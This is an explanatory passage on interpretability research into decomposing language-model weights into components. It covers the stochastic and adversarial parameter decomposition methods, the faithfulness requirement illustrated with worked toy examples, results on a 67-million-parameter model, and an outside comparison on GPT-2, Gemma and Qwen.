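On the toy network with five inputs, the stochastic method recovered the columns at about 99% of their true length, compared with about 90% for the older attribution-based method. The results were harder to judge on another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. For the matrix that follows the neurons, the attribution-based method had found 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that are all active together, which amounts to one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the second answer is right and that the first resulted from a badly chosen number of active components. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, so even this toy network had no agreed solution to check the methods against.

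*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that they had decomposed a complete but small language model. They called the new version of the method adversarial parameter decomposition because it trains against the most damaging ablations it can find, as well as random ones.

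### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues want the components to add up to the model's weights. For a weight matrix $W$ and rank-one components $u_c v_c^\top$, this means

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the components fail to capture. The method treats $\Delta$ as unimportant on every input and penalises its size. As few components as possible should be important on any one input, so training also penalises causal importance.

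Each component should also be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as one component. Restricting components to rank one isn't enough, because two unrelated circuits can add up to a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed components that seemed to serve two functions, depending on whether the value they read was strongly positive or strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty of roughly $n \log_2(1+n)$ for a component that is important $n$ times. The penalty for one component that is important 1,000 times is about 11% larger than the total for two that are important 500 times each, which encourages training to separate the two functions.

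The remaining and strictest requirement is that every set of components that includes the important ones must be enough to produce the model's output. For example, suppose a model gives "bank" a probability of 0.9 and "bed" 0.1, and two of its components cancel because component A adds 3 to the logit of "bank" and component B subtracts 3.

| Components kept, besides the rest of the model | Probability of "bank" |
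|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.99 |
| B only | 0.31 |

The requirement is met only if both A and B count as important, even though the model works with both or with neither. If neither were important, the model should also work with A alone, and it doesn't. Calling only A important fails for the same reason, and calling only B important fails because the model doesn't work with B alone either. Including both makes the explanation longer, but someone who edits A will then expect the output to change.

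### One component for every example

Bushnaq and colleagues justify this requirement with the lookup table described earlier, which has a made-up component for every training input. They add one leftover component, which they call unimportant everywhere, so that the total matches the model's weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output, but the made-up components are unrelated to how the model works and don't generalise to new inputs.

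A small example shows how the stricter test excludes this solution. Suppose a network computes $2x_1 + x_2$, so its weights are (2, 1), and the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 2), with correct outputs 3 and 4. For the input (1, 1), we make up the component (3, 0), which gives $3 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 3$. For (1, 2), we make up (0, 2), which gives $0 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 4$. All the components must add up to (2, 1), so the leftover component is (−1, −1).

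| Components kept | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| only the one made up for this input | 3 | 4 |
| both made-up components | 5 | 7 |
| the one for this input, plus the leftover | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 3 | 4 |

The outputs are right whether we remove all the unimportant components or none of them. A researcher who tested only these two cases would accept the decomposition and wrongly conclude that the network ignores $x_2$ on one input and $x_1$ on the other. The stricter test also covers the cases in between. On (1, 1), keeping the supposedly unimportant component (0, 2) while removing the other unimportant ones raises the output from 3 to 5.

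The decomposition could pass if we called all its components important on every input. But every explanation would then use all the components at once, more than a million of them for a million training examples. The undivided weights (2, 1) pass with a single component, so the penalty on importance now favours the true account.

The same requirement allows researchers to combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the components in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. If $f(x \mid S)$ is the model's output when only the components in $S$ are present, then

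$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

This follows because the combined set contains all the components that are important on either input. With the made-up components, the combined set gives 5 and 7 instead of 3 and 4. In principle, researchers could explain how the model processes single sentences, combine those explanations into an account of one behaviour, such as closing brackets, and continue until they had covered the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure that their decomposition is robust enough for this.

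### Looking for the worst ablation

Nobody can try every set. Even if we only allow components to be present or absent, 10,000 of them form about $10^{3010}$ sets. The method also allows partial removal, by multiplying each component by a number

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $g_c$ is the component's causal importance and $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1. With an importance of 0.4, it can fall no lower than 0.4.

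The stochastic method picks every $r_c$ at random, which estimates the average damage from ablation but seldom comes near the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on random ablations alone, they could find permitted ablations that made the output worse than random guessing. The adversarial version therefore also adjusts $r_c$ by gradient ascent to increase the KL divergence from the original output, while training adjusts the components to reduce it.

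A simpler approach would be to train the important components to reproduce the output by themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues say that this would give almost perfect scores but wouldn't show that they had captured more of the model's computation. One reason to agree is that the function that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, going by its published dimensions, which is roughly eight times as many as the model they decomposed. It also takes the whole passage as input, including the token the model has to predict, so its choice of components could encode information about the answer. Switching other components back on makes this harder, because the output then can't depend on exactly which ones the function left out.

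### Results for a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model used in the transcoder comparison described earlier. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components but left out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 components were still in use at the end of training, and on average 205 of these (2.1%) had some causal importance at each token position.

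Two metrics, cross-entropy loss and pretraining compute recovered, measured how well the decomposition preserved the model's predictions. A score of 12% for pretraining compute recovered means that the decomposition had the same loss as the original model did when 12% of its training was complete.

| Components used, without the leftover | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
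| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important components shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every component multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The damage looks much smaller when measured by loss than by training compute. Keeping only the components with some importance raises the loss by 0.23, which reduces the typical probability of the actual next token by about a fifth. But loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later on, so small differences in loss near the end represent a lot of training. Even an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. An explanation that recovers 12% of the compute could be missing much of what the model learned in the rest of its training.

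Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% although it had 16 million elements and replaced only one layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. GPT-4 is also much larger than their model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

The adversarial test gave worse results. The table shows the KL divergence from the original output after progressively longer searches for a damaging ablation. The searches couldn't ablate components with an importance of 1.

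| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, using natural logarithms. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing. By the method's own standard, some of the components it classifies as unimportant can matter a great deal in certain combinations.

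The decomposition seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. They also found that only 2.7% of components in a small decomposition matched several components in a large one, compared with 57% for per-layer transcoders. This second comparison is less convincing, because components from different runs of the method seldom resemble each other closely, so few would have several matches whether or not they had split.

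### Testing components in the original model

Some of the best evidence for individual components comes from removing them from the original model. After the text `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP component lowered this to 0.158, removing a different one lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model predicted other closing symbols instead, such as `)`, which suggests that these components help it predict the right kind of bracket.

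A full explanation of this prediction is much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 components that predicted the bracket correctly when all the others were reduced to their importance values. The same 14 failed completely when an adversarial search could switch other components back on. For a similar prediction, the bracket after `< u`, they selected a set of components that had to withstand such a search, and it contained 162. The 14-node graph is easier to read, but it is correct only if the rest of the model doesn't interfere.

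They also edited the model by hand. One component is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed the direction it writes to raise the probability of "o", which makes a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A small adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, did better, with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects near emoticons than the manual edit but more on other text.

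Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they chose a favourable case. Still, they predicted the edit's effect from what the component reads and writes, and they hadn't trained their method on that edit. This is better evidence that the component helps complete emoticons than another match between outputs would be.

Bushnaq and colleagues also say that working with weights avoids the need to choose a replacement value for an activation. This is only partly true, because removing a component sets its contribution to zero. If later layers rely on a constant that the component supplies, like the offset of 4 in the earlier river example, the component counts as important on every input. The language model seems to have such a component in its last attention layer. Removing it essentially destroyed the bracket prediction, but they think it mainly sets the typical size of activations.

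### How much robustness is enough?

A perfect score on the adversarial test might not be desirable. Suppose a model has 100 circuits that it isn't using on the current input, and that superposition makes each interfere slightly with the output. Fifty of them add 0.1 to the logit of "bank" and 50 subtract 0.1, so the interference cancels. If we remove each circuit with a probability of one half, the logit typically changes by about 0.5. But an adversary can remove only the 50 that subtract, which raises the logit by 5 and multiplies the odds of "bank" by about 148.

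The unused circuits are therefore important under the strict requirement. Including all of them would make the explanation much longer but, for most purposes, no more useful. Bushnaq and colleagues want the test to penalise systematic faults in a decomposition, not chance interference on one input. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of text, which was 128 passages of 512 tokens in the test above.

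A single choice of ablations caused the collapse after 160 steps across the whole batch, which makes it harder to attribute the collapse to chance interference alone. Bushnaq and colleagues think substantially more robust decompositions are possible, but they don't know how robust a decomposition has to be before explanations of single inputs can be combined safely.

Bushnaq and colleagues provisionally suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it is unlikely to fail under the ablations people will actually perform, on the inputs they care about. If someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, removing the relevant components should leave its answers about history unchanged. It doesn't matter much if removing some other, very particular combination of components would disrupt those answers. This standard is sensible for editing, but it makes mechanistic faithfulness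 a matter of degree that depends on the purpose. They accept this, and describe an explanation that leaves out the interfering circuits as mostly, but not completely, faithful.

### What a perfect score would leave open

The test evaluates every ablation by the model's final output. This is much stricter than an ordinary comparison of outputs, because the components have to preserve predictions across a family of altered networks. But it doesn't directly compare the intermediate steps.

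It also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. The earlier network outputs the larger of two signals. Suppose both signals equal 1 and each comes from its own component. If we call only the first component important, every set that contains it gives the right output, whatever we do to the second. The same is true if we call only the second important. Both explanations meet the requirement and are as short as possible, but each leaves out one of the signals. Someone who relied on the first explanation would wrongly expect removing the first component to change the output.

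Even a correct list of important components doesn't explain what they compute together. Bushnaq and colleagues connect them in attribution graphs, which aren't enough to calculate the output. The gradients behind these graphs can also be misleading. For example, if an attention head already attends almost entirely to one position, a small change to its input barely changes where it attends, so the gradient underestimates the effect of removing something upstream. Researchers would still need to work out how components combine inside the MLP's nonlinear neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on this.

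The components may also be fragments of larger mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group them by how often they are important at the same token position, but seldom used it because most components were readable on their own. This method can miss mechanisms that span several positions. For instance, the components that form the query and the key in an induction circuit may never be important at the same position.

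### An outside test on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the adversarial method on larger models. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, and compared the results with those of their own method. To measure readability, they gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one taken from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

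To test editing, the researchers chose an SAE feature at the matrix's output and removed the components with the largest estimated effect on that feature. They then measured how concentrated the resulting change was on the feature, relative to removing the same number of random components. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components did no better than random ones.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
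|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, adversarial method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out, Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Editing ratio, adversarial method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing ratio, Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's components were about as readable as chance. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found its components about as readable as ordinary transcoder features, once they ignored those with an importance below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same cut-off on the larger models, but it didn't help.

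They suspect that the final output is too distant a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. But when they also trained the adversarial method to reproduce the matrix's own output, its readability scores rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points. They were also promoting a competing method and tested only one matrix per model. The adversarial method has several settings that researchers usually need to retune for each new model, so a better-tuned version might score higher.

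The success of Cao and colleagues' method doesn't establish that it finds the models' mechanisms. The method switches each component on and off using an SAE-like feature, which probably accounts for some of the components' readability. It also doesn't require the components to add up to the weights or to remain harmless when they are supposed to be unimportant. Cao and colleagues left out the losses for both requirements because they had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Without these losses, only the size of the dictionary prevents the method from learning one component per example.
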